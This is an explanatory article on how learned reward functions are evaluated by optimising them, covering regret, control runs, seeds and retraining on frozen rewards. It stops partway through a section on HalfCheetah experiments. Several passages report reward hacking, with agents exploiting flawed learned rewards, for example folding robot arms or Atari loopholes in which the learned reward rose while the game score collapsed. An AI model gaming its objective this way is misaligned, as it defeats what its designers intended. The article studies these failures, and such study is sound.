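# Evaluating Learned Reward Functions by Optimising Them, and Comparing Models Fairly When Their Data Differ

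## Learned rewards and the true reward they stand for

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's behaviour or their judgements of what is better to infer a numerical rule for how good a situation or an action is. Engineers then train an agent to score as highly as it can on that rule. These methods exist because many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or a comfortable ride, have no obvious formula for success, but people can demonstrate them or pick the better of two attempts. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which developers tune a chatbot towards answers that people prefer.

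The learned reward is the rule this process produces, and the true reward is what people wanted that rule to capture. Outside constructed experiments, nobody can look up the true reward, so it is hard to know whether a learned reward is any good.

### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical description of an agent's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function that attaches a number to every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

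G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

A delivery robot stands in a hall with a parcel. It can leave the parcel at the front door, which earns a reward of 6 and ends the task, or step into a corridor, which earns nothing. From the corridor it can turn back, again for nothing, or go on to the office, which earns 10 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the front door has a return of 6 and the office a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy goes to the office. With γ = 0.5, the office has a return of only 5, so the optimal policy goes to the front door, even though the reward function is the same.

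Language models fit a simpler version of this scheme. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the language model is the policy. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step task, so there are no later rewards to discount.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge onto a crowded freeway. The algorithm takes recordings of what human drivers did at each moment on entry ramps and looks for the trade-off between speed and safety that would make those choices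 sensible. A common simplification is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and the gap to the next car, so the algorithm only has to find the weights.

The algorithm also needs an assumption about how the driver's choices relate to the driver's reward. Some methods assume that the driver always picks the best action. Others assume that the driver is "Boltzmann-rational", which means usually picking the better action but erring more often when the options are close in value. Real demonstrations rarely satisfy either assumption exactly, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) concede in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

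Arora and Doshi repeat an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for learning a reward function instead of just copying the driver: a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, whereas a reward function still specifies the goal, and an agent can work out new behaviour from it. This is a good reason to want the right reward function, but a weaker reason to want an inferred one, since the old demonstrations may contain no information about the new situation.

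### Inferring a reward from comparisons

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to perform. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 human judgements, made in less than an hour. For each judgement, the judge watched two clips of one to two seconds and picked the better one.

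To turn choices into a reward function, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that a person picks the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two ratings. Training adjusts the reward function to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is chosen at random, with equal odds, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. That lowers 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

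For chatbots, people compare answers instead of clips. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this might have changed. The person chose the Ramaphosa answer. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged.

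### What the data leave open

Even unlimited data may not single out one reward function, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

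Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward in the parcel task changes the returns to 12 and 18, so the office still has the higher return. Potential shaping is also harmless, though less obviously. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If the hall has a potential of 2, the corridor 4 and the finished task 0, then stepping into the corridor earns 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 and going on to the office earns 10 − 4 = 6, for a return of 1.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 7. The front door earns 6 − 2 = 4. The corridor's potential has no effect on the return, because the 0.9 × 4 added on entering is cancelled by the discounted 4 subtracted on leaving. Both returns therefore drop by 2, the potential of the starting state, and their order is unchanged.

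Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works for any choice of potentials, and that any other kind of addition can change the optimal policy in some environment. In the parcel task, for example, a flat bonus of 4 for each entry into the corridor makes it optimal never to deliver the parcel. A robot that shuttles forever between hall and corridor collects 4 on every second step, for a return of about 21, while delivering to the office gives a return of only 4 + 9 = 13.

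Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, accordingly treat two reward functions as equivalent when positive scaling and potential shaping turn one into the other:

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0.

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Their values can still be very different, so subtracting one reward table from another is a poor way to compare them. Conversely, Arora and Doshi note that two rewards that agree nearly everywhere can produce very different behaviour if they disagree on a few crucial steps.

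Other differences don't show in the agent's behaviour until its circumstances change. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three for the user.

Chance events can hide an even larger error. Suppose the robot must cross a slippery floor and drops the parcel half the time. A reward of 10 for a safe crossing and 0 for a drop averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for a safe crossing and 10 for a drop. An expert would behave the same way under either reward, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. If the floor is then dried so that nine crossings in ten succeed, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that where the new environment's transition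 probabilities differ from the old one's, demonstrations from the old environment leave the reward in the new one essentially unconstrained. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the state an action leads to, as it does here. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action taken, this particular ambiguity disappears.

Comparisons do better on the slippery floor because a person can choose between a safe crossing and a drop. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons between all possible clips would fix the reward of every possible step. This result depends on people making mistakes, because how often they pick the worse clip reveals how much worse it is. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order of the clips, which isn't enough to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. For example, such a judge would make the same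 choices whether three outcomes were worth 10, 6 and 0 or 7, 6 and 0. But a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst is worth 7 on the first scale and 4.9 on the second, so it beats a guaranteed 6 only on the first.

### Fit, prediction and result

Three questions about a learned reward are easy to confuse: whether it fits the judgements it was trained on, whether it predicts new judgements of the same kind, and whether an agent that optimises it does what people wanted.

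In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found tasks where the answers differ. They took three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, used that reward to generate 52,326 training preferences, and fitted a reward model to those preferences. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

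| Task | Accuracy on training comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after optimising the learned reward | Success after optimising the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 95.4% | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 98.7% | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 95.4% | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Optimising the learned reward made the reaching arm fold up and spin. In the feeding task, most of the example runs approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon backwards also brings it closer to the mouth. The model learned to use the signed difference in position instead of the distance, so optimising it moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

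Tien and colleagues checked whether the robot's training, rather than the learned reward, was at fault. The learned reward gave the spinning arm an average score of 45.0 and the arm trained on the true reward only 3.4, so optimisation had worked, but on the wrong objective. The accuracy figures were correct for the kind of behaviour in the test set, but optimisation led the robot to behaviour that the test set did not contain. Tien and colleagues picked tasks that show the problem, so their table is evidence that a large gap can occur, but not of how often it does.

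### Simulated people

Tien and colleagues could give the spinning arm a true score because the simulated tasks came with a reward function, which also stood in for the human judge. Replacing the human judge in this way is common practice. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives two reasons for it: nobody has access to the reward function in a real person's head, and collecting human answers for every candidate algorithm is too slow.

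The simplest simulated person, an oracle, always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they built flawed variants. One chooses randomly, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula. Another flips its answer 10% of the time. A short-sighted one gives more weight to the end of the clip, another skips pairs in which neither clip is good enough, and another declares a tie when the clips' rewards are close. The two algorithms they tested performed fairly well with the oracle, the skips and the ties, but often did badly when some answers were wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of these flaws alone may match how real people behave.

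For language models, the simulated person can be another model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores of a large reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, into random choices. The models being trained were much smaller, and the researchers hoped that the complexity of the simulator's choices would make the results more likely to carry over to people. But a learner that fits the Bradley-Terry model to these choices is making a correct assumption about how they were generated, and the same assumption is probably wrong for choices made by people.

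Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with oracle labels. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient. On most Atari games, they did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and on Qbert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Human labels sometimes did better. On a four-legged robot task, labellers were told to favour an upright posture, which turned out to help, and in the driving game Enduro they rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each human curve comes from a single run, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that oracle results are a usable first approximation to results with human labels for short clips of games and simple robots.

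*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) also tested its method, which learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", first with simulated raters and then with human participants on two robot tasks. The method outperformed an earlier rating-based method with both kinds of rating, even though the human participants varied a good deal. However, the paper's mathematical guarantees assume that a person has a fixed reward function and sorts behaviour into classes without error.

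Simulation cannot test the assumption that a person has a fixed reward function, because the experimenter supplies one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this assumption often fails for human annotators. Drawing on sixty years of survey research, they describe people who answer without having an opinion, and people who form a preference on the spot from whatever the question emphasises, so that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, since "helpful" can mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question will not expose this difference, because each annotator may answer consistently.

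When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random mistakes of the kind B-Pref simulates would tend to average out, but these inconsistencies did not. However, the flips do not establish which verdict was right, and removing annotators may also remove people whose values differ from the majority's. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that most annotators probably have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better. They worry about contested judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful.

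## Optimising a learned reward and scoring the result

In a simulated study, the experimenter knows the true reward, so they can test a learned reward directly by training an agent on it and then measuring how well the agent does under the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method (a rollout is one run of a policy) and note that the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning already used it. Tien and colleagues used the same procedure to obtain the success rates in their robot tasks.

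### The steps

1. Freeze the learned reward R̂, so that nothing later in the test can change it.
2. Pick an environment and train a policy there to earn as much of R̂ as possible.
3. Stop training and run the policy many times from a range of starting situations.
4. Add up the true reward R along each run, with the usual discounting, and take the average over runs.
5. Subtract that average from the one that the best policy for R achieves in the same environment.

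Step 4 estimates the policy's expected true return, written J(π), and step 5 gives the regret:

regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂).

Here π\* is the best policy for the true reward and π̂ is the policy obtained from the learned one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward function misspecified in an environment if its optimal policy has regret above zero there. The same reward function can lead to no regret in one environment and a lot in another.

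The environment includes the rule for when a run ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward turns −1 into +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Bradley-Terry comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish the two reward functions, because the added constant cancels, even though optimising them produces opposite results. If every run lasts a fixed number of steps, the constant does not affect behaviour and the test will not reveal it.

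### Normalised return, and an example

Regret is in the units of the true reward. A regret of 3 is large in the parcel task, where the best return is 9, and negligible in a video game with scores in the thousands. To compare tasks, researchers rescale the return so that a policy choosing actions at random scores 0 and the best policy scores 1:

normalised return = (J(π̂) − J(random)) / (J(π\*) − J(random)).

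A negative score means that the agent would have done better by acting at random. Knox and colleagues use this scale and count anything above 0.9 as near optimal. (The formula printed in their paper divides by J(π\*) alone, but the best policy would then not score 1, as they intend.)

Gleave and colleagues' example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C works well with numbers attached:

| | A | B | C |
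|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

When the agent can reach all three, it goes to A, so its true return is 1, its regret is 0 and its normalised return is 1. If A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, because C's learned reward of 0.5 is higher than B's 0.2. But C's true reward is 0 and B's is 0.6, so the agent's regret is 0.6. Choosing randomly between B and C gives an average true return of 0.3, so the agent's normalised return is (0 − 0.3) / (0.6 − 0.3) = −1, which means it does as much worse than random choice as the best policy does better.

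Scores below zero also occur with human data. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons, in two batches, from 50 people who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid of roads. With only the first batch, the usual model, which assumes that people compare the clips' total rewards, led to policies that did worse than random. The researchers gathered the second batch solely to help that model.

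Some errors in a learned reward do more harm than others, because optimisation favours whatever scores highest. While A is reachable, B's learned reward could be −100 without any effect, but a learned reward of 1.5 for C would make the agent choose C, the worst outcome. *FOUNDER* (2025), which describes a system that turns written task descriptions into goals and rewards for a simulated agent, also says that when training a policy, avoiding high scores for bad behaviour is much more important than recognising every instance of good behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want, come from rewards that are too high in some cases.

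The evaluation also needs a rule for ties. If the learned rewards of B and C were both 0.5, the agent's true return without A would be 0.6 or 0, depending on how it broke the tie. Knox and colleagues score the policy that chooses at random among all the optimal actions, which here gives 0.3. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives a formula that averages the true return over every policy that is optimal for the learned reward. An ordinary training run produces just one of the tied policies, so a reward function that ties good policies with bad ones can get a good score by luck.

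### Errors in parameters, policies and values

Studies of robots that learn from people often compare the learned parameters with the true ones instead of looking at behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed these measures. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, with true weights w and learned weights w′, a common choice is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

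α = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖).

It equals 1 when the learned weights are proportional to the true ones. Another choice is the mean squared difference between the weights.

Their example is a vehicle that trades the length of its path against jerkiness. The user cares about both equally, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate is 0.4 and 0.6, another is 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an alignment of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01, but the best path for the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the best path for the second has a regret of 0.52. (With a different destination, the second estimate came out ahead.)

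The two measures diverge because a small change in the weights may leave the best path exactly as it was or may move it to the other side of an obstacle. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that regret can be arbitrarily large at any alignment short of 1. In three robot planning problems, the correlation between alignment and the share of the achievable reward that the robot collected averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. But they drew the "learned" weights at random instead of running a learning algorithm, so the correlation might be different for the errors that real algorithms make.

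Counting the states in which the learned policy takes the wrong action isn't much better. As Arora and Doshi point out, one wrong action at a crucial moment can ruin the task and hardly change the count. They recommend inverse learning error:

ILE = ‖V(expert's policy) − V(learned policy)‖,

where V lists the expected true return from every state. ILE is a close relative of regret. Both use the true reward, and both are zero when two different policies are equally good. But regret depends only on the states where runs begin, while ILE covers all of them, and ILE takes the expert as its standard, whether or not the expert is optimal.

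The parcel task from the first section shows how regret and ILE differ. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 9 from the hall and 10 from the corridor. Suppose a learned reward makes the robot use the front door, worth 6, and turn back if it is ever in the corridor, worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If every run starts in the hall, the regret is 3. The gaps in value are 3 from the hall and 4.6 from the corridor, so the ILE, taken as their sum, is 7.6. A robot that used the front door from the hall but went on to the office from the corridor would have the same regret of 3 but an ILE of 3. Regret is the better guide if the robot will always start in the hall, but ILE gives some indication of what happens if it doesn't.

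### False positives and false negatives

The rollout method can pass a bad reward (a false positive, in Gleave and colleagues' terms) or fail a good one (a false negative). The learned reward in the A-B-C example is a false positive if A is reachable.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on a small grid in which a goal block appears in one of two corners and the agent earns 1 for covering it. Covering the block also hides it from view, and the model had learned to output about 1 whenever no goal block was visible. They confirmed this by editing the images. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the block, and close to 0 when they showed two blocks with the agent covering only one.

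Policies trained on this reward nevertheless had almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, even in a version of the grid with two goals. To make the learned reward fail, Michaud and colleagues had to imagine adding an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn nothing. More training or more evaluation runs in the original grid would not have uncovered the error, because the agent never meets a situation there in which the error matters. Finding it requires changing the environment or examining the reward function itself.

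False negatives come from failed training, because reinforcement learning works by trial and error and can get stuck. A robot that discovers the front door early and stops exploring will keep delivering there for a return of 6, even if its reward function is the true one. Anyone who looked only at that return would see a regret of 3 and might blame the reward function.

### Separating a bad reward from failed training

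In a small environment with known transition probabilities, an exact solver removes the doubt. The standard one is value iteration. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R̂(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, until the values stop changing. The best policy then takes the maximising action in each state. In the parcel task, the first pass gives the hall 6 and the corridor 10, the second raises the hall to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the third changes nothing. If a policy found in this way does badly by the true reward, the learned reward is at fault, since there was no trial-and-error training to go wrong. Knox and colleagues could work like this because their delivery map had only 100 cells.

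Experimenters cannot compute exact solutions for language models or for most robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, so they usually train a second policy on the true reward as a control. They use the same algorithm and amount of training, and score both policies with the true reward. If the control also does badly, the task was too hard for the algorithm, and the result is no evidence against the learned reward.

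Even if the control does well, the learned reward might be sound but harder to optimise. Scoring both policies with the learned reward helps to check this. If the control policy scores higher than the policy trained on the learned reward, training missed a better policy, and optimisation caused at least part of the failure. Tien and colleagues used this check to rule out failed training in their reaching task.

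A weaker check does not require a true reward. *Habitats* (2026), a framework in which agents' reward functions evolve over generations, compares each trained policy with a random one on the reward the trained policy learned from. The trained policy has to beat the random policy's average return by more than half a standard deviation. This excludes runs in which the agent learned almost nothing, but a policy can pass and still be far from optimal.

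Gleave and colleagues included a control run in a simulated maze, where a point must go round a wall to reach a goal. They trained every policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated each training run nine times.

| Reward used for training | Mean true return | 95% interval | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (control) | −5.19 | −6.04 to −4.46 | 0 |
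| Learned from true reward values | −5.47 | −6.26 to −4.70 | 0.28 |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.57 | −5.90 to −5.26 | 0.38 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | −27.3 | −27.3 to −27.3 | 22.1 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | −30.7 | −31.7 to −29.9 | 25.5 |

The control shows that PPO could handle the maze, so PPO doesn't explain the poor results of the two rewards learned from demonstrations. Policies trained alongside those two rewards had done well, and the next section takes up this puzzle. Regrets of 0.28 and 0.38 are small compared with the width of the intervals, so there is no good reason to rank either of the rewards with those regrets above the other or below the control.

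In a second maze, with the wall moved, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored −5.04 under the true reward, while the control policies, trained on the true reward itself, scored −6.59. The measured regret was therefore −1.55. Real regret is never negative, because no policy can beat the best one, so the control policies must have been some way from optimal. The two 95% intervals do not overlap, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The learned reward was probably easier for PPO to learn from. Regret measured against a control run is relative to what the algorithm achieved with the true reward, so a carelessly run control makes every learned reward look better.

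### Seeds, intervals and cost

Chance affects evaluation, because runs start in different situations and unfold differently, and training, because a random seed determines the policy's initial settings and the actions it tries. Chance in evaluation is easier to handle. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates each policy's return from 500 fixed starting states per environment. The average is an unbiased estimate, but on its own it does not show the uncertainty. The paper also uses separate starting states for choosing a policy and for the final estimate. If both used the same states, a policy chosen because it was lucky on them would also get an inflated final score.

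More evaluation episodes cannot make up for too few training seeds. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a study of robot training, is typical of current practice. It uses three training seeds, runs 2,000 evaluation episodes for each, and reports the mean and standard deviation across seeds. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, its success rate measured over 2,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. But if policies from different seeds vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three seeds has a standard error of at least 5/√3, or about 2.9 points, however many episodes each policy runs.

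Whether to report the average or the best seed depends on what is being tested. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) searches for good reward functions using a single fixed seed, then trains and tests an agent five times on each of the ten candidates from each method. Someone who only wants one good policy can keep the best, but a test of the reward function needs the average, because one good policy out of five may be a fluke.

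Reward learning also depends on the random seed. For each method that learned from demonstrations, Gleave and colleagues trained five reward models and kept the one with the highest true return. This is a mild form of tuning on the true reward, and they acknowledge that it favours those methods, although they still came last.

Gleave and colleagues computed their 95% intervals by bootstrapping. This means drawing nine values at random from the nine returns, allowing repeats, and taking their mean. After repeating this 10,000 times, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. This method does not assume the returns follow a bell curve, but with only nine training runs the interval can only be rough.

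This repetition takes a lot of computing time. On a very simple task, a point moving along a line, PPO took 16 minutes to train one policy. Training on five reward functions with three seeds each would take more than four hours, whereas a quick version of the direct comparison that Gleave and colleagues propose took 17 seconds. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* avoids the rollout method because training any policy in its environments takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal one is intractable.

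### Rewards that suit one algorithm

The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the seeds. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this for hand-written reward functions in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, writing one, training an agent with it, and adjusting it after seeing the result. Booth and colleagues suspected that this process produces reward functions that work only with the algorithm used during design.

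The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

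Booth and colleagues first ran 5,196 such reward functions through Q-learning with different discount factors and learning rates. They ranked the reward functions by true score under each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 reward functions written by experts and tried with four algorithms, τ was between −0.08 and 0.25.

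In the most extreme case, a reward function had an average total of 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison 30 times and got 90% bounds on the averages of 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. The original 232,055 is above the DDQN range, as one might expect of a result picked for being extreme, but the difference between the algorithms was real.

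These totals add up the true score over all of training, so a reward function that leads to the right behaviour slowly gets a low total even if the final policy is perfect. The rollout method described above scores only the finished policy, so rankings from different algorithms would probably agree more than they did here.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of these, 22 tried more than one reward function and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest layouts. The researchers counted 15 of the 22 (68%) as overfitting, because another reward function they had tried beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points on at least one of three standard algorithms.

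The threshold of 20,000 points is fairly low, since over 5,000 training episodes it amounts to four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Each comparison also used averages of ten runs, so chance may account for some of the 15. But chance can hardly explain the difference for the participant who tried a reward function that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and then submitted one that averaged 1,031.

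Value iteration gave a cleaner result because it removes the learning algorithm from the comparison. Booth and colleagues solved the task exactly for each submitted reward function and checked whether the resulting policy matched the best achievable true score. 83% of the submissions passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were as far apart as possible.

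The usual mistake was to rank the four conditions by how good they seemed. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent collects that 0.5 at every step it spends by the water, so when the food is far away, the best policy for this reward function is to stay by the water, even though 0.5 seems like sensible credit for getting halfway. Changing the algorithm would not fix this reward function, whereas one that is only overfitted may work well with another algorithm.

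The 68% figure is not an estimate for learned rewards, because people who adjust four numbers after every training run fit them to the algorithm they are using. When a reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, the algorithm that will later optimise it has no influence on it, unless researchers choose the model's size or features by looking at the returns of trained policies, or a method trains the reward and the policy together. The study also covers only one small task, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge.

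The score still depends on the algorithm and settings used in step 2 of the rollout method, as well as on the learned reward. A reward model that beats another under PPO may lose to it under DDQN, or under PPO with a different learning rate. If the task is small enough, an exact solver avoids this problem. Otherwise, the experimenter can repeat the comparison, including the control run, with a second algorithm and trust the ranking more if it stays the same. A learning rate chosen to suit the true reward may also suit a learned reward badly, particularly if the two rewards are on different scales, and part of the resulting regret would then be due to the learning rate.

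## Retraining a new policy on the frozen reward

In the maze study by Gleave and colleagues, the two rewards learned from demonstrations were useless for training a new policy. Yet the policy learned alongside each reward solved the maze about as well as a policy that was trained on the true reward and scored −5.19.

| Reward | True return of the policy trained alongside it | True return of a new policy trained on the finished reward |
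|---|---|---|
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 |

Anyone who judged these rewards by the policies trained alongside them would have concluded that reward learning had worked. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call the stricter test relearning, which uses the rollout method with a new, randomly initialised policy that had no part in producing the reward.

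### Why the original policy can do well

Both rewards in the table came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). As *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy's reward comes from the classifier. The policy then becomes more like the expert, the classifier trains on the new mixture, and the cycle repeats until, if all goes well, the policy behaves like the expert. By then almost every step in the classifier's new training data comes from a good run, so little in that data keeps the reward low for mistakes the policy stopped making long ago.

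A new policy starts by making those blunders. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policy took, but not for the different steps a policy takes when it learns from scratch.

Suppose the hall in the parcel task also has a cupboard, where leaving the parcel ends the task with a true return of 0. Early in training the robot tries the cupboard, people rate it poorly, and the robot learns to go to the office instead. All new comparisons are then between routes to the office. As the reward model is trained on them, its score for the cupboard drifts up to 12, and nobody notices because the robot no longer goes there. The original policy still has a true return of 9. A new robot trained on the frozen reward model tries everything. The cupboard scores 12 and the office 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it learns to leave the parcel in the cupboard, for a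 true return of 0. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data would make this drift less likely, but wouldn't help with places the first robot never visited.

A new policy can also fail when the learned reward has the right optimum. If the reward is accurate near the goal but erratic elsewhere, a policy that already reaches the goal will continue to do so, while one trained from scratch gets no useful guidance. Like a control run, scoring both policies with the learned reward helps to distinguish this problem from a wrong optimum.

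In theory, AIRL's best-fitting reward equals the true reward up to a constant, provided the true reward depends only on the state. But *EvIL* (2024) found that rewards from conventional inverse reinforcement learning consistently failed to train optimal agents from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. In one setting of *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), none of the algorithms tested recovered a reward that could get the simulated robot Ant to move.

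As part of its remedy, *EvIL* tunes potential shaping so that a new agent learns quickly. Shaping doesn't correct the goal, so any improvement it brings must come from better guidance.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

The gap between original and retrained policies also appears when the reward comes from comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games, with the game score as the true reward. Each agent began by imitating an expert's demonstrations and then played for 50 million steps. In the fullest version, a simulated judge compared 6,800 pairs of clips during training, and the researchers trained the reward model further after every 100,000 steps.

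Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though it learned from a finished reward model and the first agent had learned from half-trained versions. Picking the best run should, if anything, have favoured the frozen reward.

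In those three games the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, so the new agents optimised the learned reward successfully, but it was the wrong objective. Ibarz and colleagues think badly timed rewards explain some of the loopholes. The learned reward tracked the score more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit badly timed rewards in some games.

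The original agents had similar dips, but they were temporary. Once an agent began to exploit a loophole, clips of the exploit appeared among the comparisons and the judge could mark them down. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains. This helps produce a good agent, but it corrects the reward only for the exploits that this agent discovered, and a new agent may discover others.

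### More training for the original policy, worse rewards for new ones

McKinney and colleagues studied why relearning fails. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is mostly its forward speed, minus a penalty for large motor commands. They added the robot's position to the reward model's inputs to make sure it had all the information it needed.

A simulated judge made 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips over 50 rounds, and the original policy trained on the latest reward between rounds. McKinney and colleagues varied only how long this policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, or 20,000 to 160,000 per round. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, froze the ten rewards, and trained five new policies on each with the same algorithm.

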